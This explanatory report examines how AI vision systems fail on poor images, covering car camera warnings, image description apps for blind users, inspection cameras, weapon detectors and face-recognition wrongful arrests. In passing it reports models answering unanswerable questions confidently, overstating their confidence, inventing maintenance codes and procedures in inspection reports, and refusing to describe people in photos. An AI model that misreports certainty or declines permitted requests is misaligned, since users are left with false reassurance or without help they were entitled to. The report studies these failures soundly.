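The sensitive setting misses a quarter as many bad minutes, but it gives almost one false alarm a day, so a driver might soon ignore it. The strict setting bothers drivers less but gives no warning in 12 minutes when the driver needs one. Which setting is safer depends on how drivers respond, not on error counts alone.

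The right threshold for acting, like the one for declining to answer, depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If acting fully prevents the danger, the system should act when the probability of danger is above $F/(F+M)$, where $F$ is the harm from a false alarm and $M$ is the harm from a missed danger.

A car can warn the driver at a much lower probability of danger than it needs for braking, because unnecessary braking on a busy road can cause a rear-end crash. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary chime, the car should chime when the probability of danger is above about 1%. If unnecessary braking is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary chime, the car should brake only when the probability is above about 17%.

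NHTSA has asked how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility in updates since April 2023, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

The same day it sent those questions, NHTSA announced the end of a separate investigation into unexpected braking by about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened the investigation. It counted 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It found that the braking did not bring following cars close enough to cause a collision.

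The drop suggests that the braking problem became much rarer, although drivers may also have stopped reporting it. It doesn't show that Tesla reduced false braking by making the software ignore more real hazards, since better software can reduce both errors at once. No public evidence links the braking updates to the nine crashes in poor visibility. To test for a link, NHTSA would need to run the software from before and after each update on the same recordings of fog, glare and dust, and compare false braking and missed hazards.

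The choice is harder when a car has no driver to warn. Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reports that in May 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla how its planned robotaxis in Austin, Texas, would react to reduced visibility. The software in such a car has to slow down or find a safe place to stop, and it has to start while the cameras can still see one.

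## How reliable are descriptions of photographs taken by blind people?

A blind person who photographs a medicine box cannot see whether the label is sharp, well lit and inside the frame, and cannot check the model's answer against the picture. A driver, by contrast, can still look through the windscreen when a car's cameras fail. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of 3D modelling tools for blind people, reports that some users believe AI is more reliable than it is, which makes errors harder to catch.

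### What people ask about

In March 2025, Garg, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used AI to describe images (*It's trained by non-disabled people*, 2025). The most popular tools were Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, two phone apps that use vision-language models. About 69% of respondents would mostly or always use AI instead of a person to read a food label. The figure was 45% for medicine labels, 37% for allergens and about 27% for expiry dates.

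The figure for medicine is surprisingly high, given that several AI tools carry warnings against that use. But a general warning doesn't indicate whether a particular photograph is readable. Most respondents said they preferred human help when safety mattered most, though many evidently don't apply that preference to medicine labels.

A description that gets a medicine, dose or oven setting wrong can injure someone, whereas a mistake about a soup's flavour only spoils a meal. At a street crossing, the traffic may also have changed by the time the description arrives.

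### VizWiz

VizWiz began as a phone app that let blind people photograph something and record a spoken question about it for sighted people to answer. In 2018, Danna Gurari and colleagues released a collection of these questions as a test for AI systems. According to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026), 27% of the collection's 20,523 training questions and 32% of its 4,319 validation questions are unanswerable. This can happen because the photograph is too blurred, the object is outside the frame, or the answer was never visible.

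Five crowd workers also labelled the quality of each photograph. They noted blur, bad framing, rotation, obstruction and poor light, and said whether they could recognise the content. Garg and colleagues selected 14,398 photographs that contained text and that at least three of the five workers could describe. Even in this group, 38% had a flaw that four or more workers noticed, and only 18% were almost free of flaws.

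The original VizWiz challenge included a separate task of predicting which questions were answerable. It scored how well a system ranked the questions, so a good score doesn't show that a model will decline an unanswerable question when asked to answer it. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline, using 346 answerable and 166 unanswerable VizWiz questions. The models first received an ordinary prompt, then one with an instruction to abstain, combined with a method that favours words the real photograph supports more than a noisy copy does. The table shows how often five open models declined. The shares for answerable questions are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

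| Model | Unanswerable, ordinary prompt | Answerable, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable, new method | Answerable, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% | 1% | 79% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 25% | 2% | 80% | 33% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 11% | under 1% | 69% | 18% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11% | under 1% | 51% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16% | under 1% | 70% | 17% |

With an ordinary prompt, every model answered at least about three quarters of the unanswerable questions. With the new method, Qwen3-VL declined 117 of the 166 unanswerable questions, up from 27, but it also declined 58 answerable ones, up from one. Its score for correct answers fell from 37.5% to 27.2%. These figures depend on the crowd workers' judgments, and for some questions labeled "unanswerable", several workers gave the same answer.

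Commercial models have a similar problem on ordinary photographs. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found that three commercial models declined to answer only 16% of unanswerable questions on average. When asked directly whether a question was answerable, the models recognised 95% of the unanswerable ones but also rejected about 32% of the answerable ones.

In *HalluPrism*, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) replaced photographs from VizWiz and three other benchmarks with a blank image. They scored four open models on how much confidence remained, how strongly the models reacted to degraded images, and how strongly they reacted to reworded questions. Retained confidence was the highest of the three scores in 99.7% of cases. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the photographs, because a model that confidently says it cannot answer from a blank image also counts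 as retaining confidence.

### Naming a product in a poor photograph

Garg and colleagues also tested four models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, with no serious false details.

| Flaws in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
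| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

The researchers could identify every product, sometimes after searching for it online, so most of these photographs still contained enough evidence to identify the product. In one case, all four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred and rotated photograph that cut off half of the "M". The best remedy for such errors is a model that reads poor photographs better. Some rotation errors may be easier to fix, since an app can rotate the photograph before the model reads it.

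Some failures were omissions rather than false statements, because a caption that said "beans" without the type also counted as wrong. The researchers told the models in the prompt to avoid vague language, which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt, and did not measure confidence. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since then.

The test was too easy in other ways. Garg and colleagues left out photographs in which they could not identify the product. They also could not reliably label expiry dates or ingredient lists, so the 98.5% doesn't cover some of the details that matter most for safety. Medicine may be harder too. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages, only 46% of which were legible.

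### Reading small print

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces OCR-Robust, a test of how well AI systems read and reason about text in degraded images. Of its 812 questions, 482 concern mostly running text, such as documents, receipts and handwriting, and 330 concern charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The researchers tested 18 systems on the clean images and 15 degraded versions of each, using five types of corruption at three severities. The table shows each system's accuracy on clean images and in its worst condition. The worst-condition figure is calculated from the share of clean-image accuracy the system kept.

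| Model | Text, clean | Text, worst | Charts and tables, clean | Charts and tables, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 60% | 72% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 80% | 70% | 78% | 49% |

On average, the 18 systems kept 83% of their clean-image accuracy in the worst condition for text, but only 68% for charts and tables. This suggests that an app may read the name on a package correctly but misread the nutrition table or dosing chart. The evidence is indirect, because the charts and tables did not come from packages. One of the most harmful corruptions also shifted the red, green and blue parts of the image against each other, which is not a typical fault in blind people's photographs.

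Two flaws together can also lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Pixelation and artificial snow together lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 12.7 points, almost twice that sum, although some other pairs did less harm than their sum. Cheng and colleagues told the models to give only the answer and did not measure confidence, so OCR-Robust doesn't show whether a model would warn a user that a label was unreadable.

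Labels in less common scripts may be even harder to read. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) reports that six models all read documents less accurately when they looked old and worn, and that the models lost more accuracy on scripts with less training data than on the most common ones.

### How users notice errors

Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues rated how often they encountered different caption errors, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Captions that left out critical information averaged 3.8, inaccurate ones 3.2 and completely invented ones 2.7. These ratings probably understate the problem, because people can report only the errors they notice. In an earlier experiment that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants noticed only half of an app's mistakes about common food items.

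More than half of the respondents rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. Those who noticed errors found them by asking a sighted person or from their own experience. One knew they had never owned the medicine an app named. Another noticed that a prescription was taking far too long to finish and called the pharmacy. That person may have been taking the wrong dose, but the survey doesn't record an injury. An app also described one respondent's canned pears as peaches. Her husband is very allergic to peaches, so the opposite mistake could have caused a reaction.

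The survey provides evidence of errors and near misses, but not of serious injuries. It was not designed to count injuries, and people cannot report errors they never discover.

### Several readings or a confidence figure?

Users can catch more errors when they compare several descriptions. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to find unreliable claims about nine difficult images. For each image, participants got one description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a combined version that showed where the nine agreed and disagreed.

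| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims found per image | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Same, for images of poor quality | 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Part of the increase is automatic because nine descriptions contain more claims to doubt than one. But participants were still selective. Of the 118 claims they flagged in the combined version, 13 (11%) were false alarms, compared with 5 of 24 (21%) for the single description.

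Almost all the claims that participants flagged in the combined version were points on which the descriptions differed. Looking for disagreement fails when every model makes the same mistake, and it can cast doubt on a correct detail that only one model mentions. With only one description, participants paid attention to its tone. One person considered a factually wrong description very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps".

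The 15 participants disagreed about how an app should show its uncertainty. Five preferred to hear which models supported a claim, four wanted percentages, four wanted no indicator, and two wanted phrases such as "well supported". The percentages were the share of the nine descriptions that agreed, not the chance of being right. Eleven participants liked a short summary of agreements and disagreements best, so an app could offer that first and make the percentages optional.

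### Help with the next photograph

Many users would also benefit from better help with taking the photo. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, two thirds of those who answered the question said taking the photo was the hardest part of getting a description, and most respondents usually needed two or three attempts. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or barcode into view. Of those who commented on the beeps, 14 were positive and 27 were negative or mixed. Some said the beeps pushed them to fit the whole object into the frame when they needed only a small part of it.

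Be My AI can suggest a new photograph or a call to a volunteer, and 26 of the 47 people who commented on its feedback were positive. Others complained that the feedback came only after they had taken the picture and did not explain what to change. Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photograph had failed. A message such as "The right edge of the label is cut off, so move the phone to the right" would help more than "the image is unclear". But even perfect instructions may not help people who cannot hold a phone steady because of another disability.

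### What a refusal costs

When an app declines to answer, the user can take another photograph, ask a sighted person or go without the information. Services such as Be My Eyes and Aira connect blind people with sighted helpers by video, but a helper isn't always available or welcome. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% of respondents said they would mostly or always use AI instead of a person.

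Apps can also decline to describe a photograph for reasons unrelated to image quality. GPT-4o refused to describe people when Chen and colleagues tried it, and *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports that Be My AI told one user only that a picture showed "a person". If users cannot tell these refusals from ones caused by a bad photograph, they may waste time retaking the picture.

With GPT-4.1, whether an app should caption a photograph or decline depends on the task. If the app can detect only that a photograph has a flaw, the caption has about a 75% chance of being correct. Under the rule for declining, the app should then answer only if an error is less than about four times as bad as a refusal. For a photograph without flaws, the limit is about 66 times, which is high enough for identifying most groceries but possibly not for checking for an allergen. An app that rejected every flawed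 photograph in this test would have prevented 284 wrong captions and withheld 846 correct ones.

Garg and colleagues recommend that apps withhold only the doubtful part of a description. The app could have identified the can of pears as canned fruit and said that it couldn't read the type. The user would then know what to look for in the next photograph and wouldn't risk trusting a guess of peaches.

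## What goes wrong when inspection and security cameras deliver poor images?

A blind person who doubts a description can take another photograph, but cameras on production lines and school buildings run for months with nobody looking at most of their images. One dirty lens can therefore spoil thousands of images before anyone notices. An inspection system that misses a crack reports "no defect", and a weapon detector that misses a gun sends no alert. Neither result shows whether the camera had a clear view.

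### How small defects disappear

A crack in a rail or a bridge can be less than a millimetre wide, so a degraded image can fail to show it even when the rail or bridge is easy to recognise. Movement and vibration smear the image by the speed multiplied by the exposure time. An inspection train at 72 km/h covers 20 metres per second, so an exposure of a ten-thousandth of a second smears the image by 2 millimetres. A crack 0.5 millimetres wide that runs across the direction of travel keeps only about a quarter of its contrast. In poor light, the camera must either use a longer exposure, which increases the smear, or collect fewer photons, which increases the noise.

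Dirt on a lens covers the same part of every frame. Dirt on a factory part can hide a scratch or look like one, and JPEG compression can erase a hairline crack. Silt in the water around a pier or pipeline scatters light much as fog does. In the fog study's underwater test, one small model seldom chose "I don't know" even when it was guessing.

A vision-language model can also lose a defect that the camera captured. According to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), the encoders in most such models shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels across. An inspection image 640 pixels across then shrinks by a factor of at least 1.9 in each direction, and a crack 2 pixels wide ends up about 1 pixel wide. Some newer encoders take larger images, but even Gemma 3's, which takes images 896 pixels across, would shrink a bridge photograph 4,000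 pixels wide by a factor of about 4.5. Cutting the photograph into tiles avoids this loss, but the model then has to process many more images.

The same paper describes general-purpose models that write fluent inspection reports with incorrect maintenance codes, the wrong urgency and references to procedures that don't exist. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the quality of the writing whether the model detected the defect.

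### What the defect tests measure

*VID-AD* (Nakata et al., 2026) tests inspection under poor capture conditions. Its dataset has ten scenarios, photographed against white, cable and mesh backgrounds, in low light and with blur. The anomalies are logical, meaning that the arrangement is wrong although each part may be intact. A vision-language model describes the images in words, and the system looks for anomalies by comparing these descriptions instead of pixels. Nakata et al. conclude that this makes detection less sensitive to backgrounds and poor capture, but that detection then depends on how easily words can express the difference.

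That limit matters for small defects. One description of a dimly lit image was "There are three objects in the image." That description can reveal that a fourth part is missing, but not that one of the three is cracked. The study's AUROC measures how well the system separates normal images from abnormal ones, unlike the AUROC used for confidence, which measures error detection. A high value therefore doesn't show that the system would flag an image as too dark to judge.

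Models can do well on larger defects. In *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (2026), several models outlined building defects without special training and scored 0.68 to 0.69 for overlap with the correct outlines, where 1 is perfect, about the same as specialised networks. But each question in the benchmark builds on the model's earlier answers, so early mistakes can spread. In a real inspection, a model that missed a crack in a blurred photograph could then report the number, size and urgency of defects as if the surface were intact.

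These scores measure how well models find and describe defects, not how confident they are. The closest evidence on confidence is the fog study, in which small models confidently answered "No" when asked about objects hidden in thick fog. Those were everyday objects, so the result may not carry over to cracks, but "Is there a defect?" is also a yes-or-no question.

### One defective part in a thousand

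Suppose a factory makes a million parts and 1,000 of them are defective. With clear images, its inspection system catches 95% of the defective parts. Then the camera's mount comes loose, and blur cuts the detection rate to 60%. In both cases, the system wrongly rejects 1% of the good parts.

| | Clear images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts caught | 950 | 600 |
| Defective parts missed | 50 | 400 |
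| Good parts rejected | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.00% | 98.96% |
| Share of passed parts that are defective | 0.005% | 0.040% |

Eight times as many defective parts leave the factory, but accuracy falls by only 0.035 percentage points. A system that passed every part without inspecting it would be 99.9% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy before or after that drop.

Confidence is hardly more useful here, even with perfect calibration. A perfectly calibrated model would average 99.995% confidence in "no defect" on clear images and 99.96% on blurred ones. It would still report 99.9% on a completely black image, because only one part in a thousand is defective. The factory instead needs to know the chance that the system would have caught a defect if there had been one.

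The factory can measure this by passing known defective parts under the camera. Out of 20 such parts, the system should catch about 19 on clear images and 12 on blurred ones. If the factory stopped the line whenever the system caught fewer than 16, it would detect the blur about 95% of the time and stop needlessly in about 0.3% of checks. A random sample would work poorly because 1,000 ordinary parts contain only one defect on average.

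How much the blur matters depends on the cost of a missed defect. If a second look always finds the defect, re-inspecting every part that passed on clear images is worthwhile only when a miss costs at least about 20,000 times as much as a second look. On blurred images, that threshold falls to about 2,500 times. A missed crack in a brake part could easily cost that much, though one in a plastic lid may never do so.

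### The weapon alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert Gun Detect, which searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms, flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and found a crisp packet. Omnilert describes a system that detects objects and sends alerts, not a vision-language model that answers questions.

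People had already caught the mistake. The sequence below comes mainly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

- At 7:04 p.m., the school system received the alert. Omnilert's own monitoring staff had looked at the image and forwarded it.
- By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
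- At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The responding officers received a much firmer claim than the original alert, which three reviewers had already rejected.

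It is unclear whether a poor image caused the false alert. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun, and that most people would still see one. Allen said that the image police showed him looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert withheld the picture on privacy grounds. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the hand and, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, to the object's reflective properties. The lighting explanation therefore comes from the vendor and is not an official finding that the camera delivered a degraded image. The alert was quickly cancelled, which suggests that a person could tell from the footage that there was no gun, although the reviewers had a short video as well as the still image.

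### What a 90% alert means

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that police handcuffed all four. Their lawyers also allege that the system reported a 90% probability of a gun (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026).

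The district's own record makes it hard to take such a number literally. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that the monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the forwarded alerts required the police. At those rates, about 40 of every 1,000 flagged objects would reach the schools, and fewer than one would require the police.

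The lawsuit goes too far in treating this as a false-positive rate above 99%. Some alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look, and an alert can be useful without leading to a call to the police. The published figures also don't separate alerts by score, so outsiders can't check how often a 90% alert showed a real gun. But if nine in ten did, high-scoring alerts must have been very rare. The score more plausibly measures how closely an object resembles a gun than the chance that a pupil is carrying one.

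GovTech reported that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had worked as designed, and that the superintendent said it "did what it was supposed to do". Police said officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. The school system accepted the inspector general's recommendations and retrained its administrators. After the lawsuit was filed, an Omnilert spokesperson said the company was reviewing it and was "truly sorry for the fear" the students and their families had experienced, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

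A second lawsuit concerns the opposite error, a missed gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, at Antioch High School in Nashville. An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shooting. The student's lawyers argue that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit the system. No court has established this. An image-quality warning might have alerted the school to the camera's limits there if the gun was too small or too dark in the picture, but even a sharp image would not have shown a hidden gun.

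### Why a similarity score is not a probability

Face-recognition systems are vision networks that compare faces. They turn the face in the investigator's picture, called the probe image, into a vector $u$, and compare it with a vector $v$ for each photograph in a database. A common measure of similarity is

$$s=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A vendor can convert $s$ to a scale from 0 to 100 in many ways without changing the order of the results. A score of 93% therefore means that two vectors are close on that vendor's scale, not that 93% of such matches are the same person.

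The chance that a match is right also depends on the size of the database. Suppose the database contains a million people, and one innocent person in 100,000 would score at least as high as the match. About ten innocent people would then reach that score. If the culprit is also in the database and scores as high, each of the eleven candidates has a 9% chance of being the culprit, provided nothing else separates them. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, however high the score.

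A grainy or shadowed picture lacks some of the details that distinguish one face from another, so the right person's score can fall and more strangers can come close to it. If blur made high scores ten times as common among innocent people, there would be about 100 innocent candidates instead of ten. The culprit would then make up about 1% of the candidates, even though the number on the screen could still be 93%.

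### Photographs of a screen

The clearest claim that a poor image contributed to a wrongful arrest comes from Florida. Jacksonville Beach police were looking for a man suspected of trying to abduct a child at a McDonald's. According to CBS News's account of the lawsuit, an officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the photographs through the FACESNXT system, which returned a "93% match on facial features" to a man named Dillon, who lived five hours away.

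A 2015 training presentation for FACESNXT warned that off-axis framing and uneven lighting could produce a poor sample. According to Law Commentary, Dillon's lawyers say that the pictures were shadowed and off-axis, and that police could have used high-resolution copies of the original video. If so, the investigators lost visual evidence that they could easily have kept.

The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) also alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant did not mention the low quality of the probe image or a search of licence-plate records that had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. Police then showed a set of photographs that included Dillon to a witness who, according to the complaint, had not seen the crime. An identification made this way isn't independent of the software's match, because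 the software picks people who resemble the suspect and a witness may pick the same person for the same reason.

The city declined to comment on the lawsuit, Orlando Weekly reported. The lawsuit cites an earlier remark by Jacksonville's sheriff that if anyone offered a face-recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office.

Image quality is unknown in three other cases. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports that a North Carolina man spent more than 50 days in jail over a Jacksonville crime he did not commit. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps, who was arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 and spent six months in jail, is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. In Kentucky, police arrested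 Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". This principle would also apply to a match from a sharp photograph.

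No court or official inquiry has established poor image quality as the cause in any of these six incidents.

| Incident | Kind of system | Role of poor image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Kenwood High School, false alert | Weapon detector | Lighting blamed by the vendor; not established |
| Antioch High School, missed gun | Weapon detector | Alleged |
| Dillon, Florida | Face recognition | Alleged |
| North Carolina man, Florida | Face recognition | Unknown |
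| Lipps, Tennessee | Face recognition | Unknown |
| Osorio, Kentucky | Face recognition | Unknown |

If the original video still exists, an examiner could help settle the question in Dillon's case by running the same search with frames taken directly from the video. If Dillon dropped far down the list, the phone photographs would be the likely cause of the false match. If he stayed near the top, the software had probably confused two men who look alike, and a better picture would not have prevented the false match.

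## What do people do with a warning, and what do safety rules require?

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². A warning 2 seconds before impact leaves the driver 60 metres.

### How long drivers take to respond

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies of cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to do so, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In data on 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

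If a driver takes $t$ seconds to start braking, a car at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ can stop in time only if the warning comes at least $t+v/(2a)$ seconds before it would reach the obstacle. The table applies this formula at 30 metres per second, treating takeover time as the time until the driver brakes.

| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 s (fastest manufacturer average) | 25 m | 3.0 s |
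| 2.72 s (average across studies) | 82 m | 4.9 s |
| 19.79 s (slowest study average) | 594 m | 21.9 s |

With a 2-second warning, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds hits the obstacle at full speed.

The journal version of *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites an analysis in which drivers generally took longer when they had more time available, so the longest times do not mean that drivers need 20 seconds in an emergency. But a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others, and the average does not show how slow they are. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that Eriksson and Stanton found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent, and that they argued researchers should report the whole distribution.

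Fog doesn't seem to make drivers respond faster. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people took over a simulated car in 18 scenarios that varied in visibility, the gap to the car ahead and that car's acceleration. Their average reaction time was 3.12 seconds, and visibility had no significant effect on it. The participants faced one takeover after another, so a driver who hasn't needed to intervene for weeks may well be slower.

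Tesla's FSD requires the driver to watch the road throughout, so these times don't apply directly to the crashes NHTSA is investigating. An attentive driver could respond sooner, but one who has stopped paying attention could be as slow as the people in these studies.

### Clinicians who get wrong advice

Doctors usually have more time than drivers, but they can still accept a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output over contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A confident misreading of a blurred scan can lead to an error of commission, and a missing image-quality warning can lead to an error of omission.

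*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
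| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop reflects both the loss of helpful advice and the harm from bad advice, because the study compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided reading. Still, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong, so a hospital cannot assume that an expert will catch the software's errors.

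*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares the same people's answers before and after they saw AI feedback on X-ray examinations. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. Part of the gain probably came from taking a second look or from the AI being right on easier cases. Otherwise, even a yes/no tool that guessed at random would improve accuracy by about 4 points overall, which is implausible.

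*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than without AI. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is a particular problem with degraded images because the blur that misleads the model also makes its answer harder for a clinician to check.

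### Does showing the uncertainty help?

A confidence figure can help people decide when to trust a system without improving their final decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, where participants predicted people's incomes with a model's help. The paper suggests that accuracy improves only if the person knows something the model does not. A radiologist with the patient's earlier scans can use a low confidence figure, but someone with only the same blurred image as the model may just replace its guess with their own.

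*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions with help from a simulated AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right. The questions were text, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to doubt about a photograph.

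The closest evidence on images is Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which blind and low-vision people found more of the unreliable claims when they could compare several descriptions.

Explanations are a weaker remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People may also feel more certain without being more accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not rise and fall with the tool's accuracy. They reported slightly more confidence with the tool, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

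All of this depends on how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The small model that stated 87% confidence on Ferdous's darkest photographs would have made users trust its answers more, though most were wrong.

### What false alarms do to attention

People who hear many false alarms learn that an alarm usually means nothing, so they respond late or not at all. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants responded to alarms at a rate close to the share of alarms that were true.

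This can reverse the apparent advantage of a sensitive warning. In the earlier example of a car with 30 minutes of poor camera view a year, 8% of the sensitive setting's alarms were justified, compared with 38% of the strict setting's. A driver who responded to alarms at those rates would act in about 2 of the 27 bad minutes that the sensitive setting detected and about 7 of the 18 that the strict one detected. Real drivers may not behave like this, because looking up at the road takes little effort and ignoring a true alarm can be fatal. But counting detections alone overstates what a sensitive warning achieves.

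Drivers can also turn a warning off. A recital in the EU's vehicle safety law, as reproduced by Lexaris, says they should be able to switch off speed assistance if, for example, bad weather causes false warnings. If drivers also switched off a warning about poor camera views in bad weather, they would lose it when they need it most.

### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes vehicle rules that many countries use. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement, so these rules did not apply to the crashes NHTSA is investigating.

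UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. In its original version, the system "shall aim to detect the applicable system boundaries", which are the conditions beyond which it is not designed to work. The regulation uses this weaker wording, "shall aim to", for duties that "might not always be appropriate or achievable". When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must end its assistance in a controllable way and "immediately notify the driver". If it detects that a boundary is approaching, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time", but the regulation doesn't specify how many seconds that is.

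The regulation is stricter about a blocked sensor, such as a lens covered in mud, than about fog, although both can hide a pedestrian. It treats a blocked sensor as a failure, which the system "shall be capable of detecting". Fog and light conditions appear only in a guidance list of possible boundaries. If a system cannot detect one of its declared boundaries, the manufacturer must document this and convince the approval authority that it doesn't make the system unsafe.

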